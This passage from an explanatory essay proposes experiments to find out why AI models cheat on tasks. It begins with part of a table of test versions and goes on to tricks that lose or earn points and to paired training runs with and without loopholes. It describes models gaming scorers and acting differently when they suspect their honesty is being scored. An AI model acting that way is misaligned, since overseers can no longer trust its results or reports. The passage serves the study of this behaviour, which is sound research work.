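| The familiar trick visibly loses points | Avoids the trick | Reports that the task is impossible | Uses the trick, at least at first |
| Only an unfamiliar trick earns a pass | Looks for it | Reports that the task is impossible | Tries familiar tricks or gives up |

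The first version distinguishes models that follow the user from the others, and the next two distinguish models that pursue a high score from those that act out of habit. Real models may well show a mixture. For example, a model might treat every prompt as a test out of habit, and then pursue a high score flexibly on the assumption that the user wants one. Repeating the experiment with many requests and kinds of task would show how much of the behaviour each explanation accounts for.

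The experiment could fail if the model suspects that the researchers are really scoring its honesty. A drive for score would then also lead it to report honestly, and it would look like a model that follows the prompt. The researchers would therefore have to give it convincing evidence that the visible scorer is the one that counts. The experiment could also fail if they don't know which tricks are already familiar to the model, so they would need access to the training data. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to have this access and to run the models themselves, so that they can trace misbehaviour to particular parts of training and see what the agents would do in other circumstances.

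Developers could also train two copies of a model on the same tasks, but remove every loophole they can find from one copy's tasks. If only the copy trained with loopholes cheats later, even in fields where it had no chance to cheat during training, the likely cause is that training rewarded cheating. The three versions of the test could then show whether that copy had learned a drive or a set of habits. To establish that "get a high score" is the criterion of an inner search, researchers would still have to replace that criterion inside the model and see its plans change to match, as in the test proposed for the Sokoban network.
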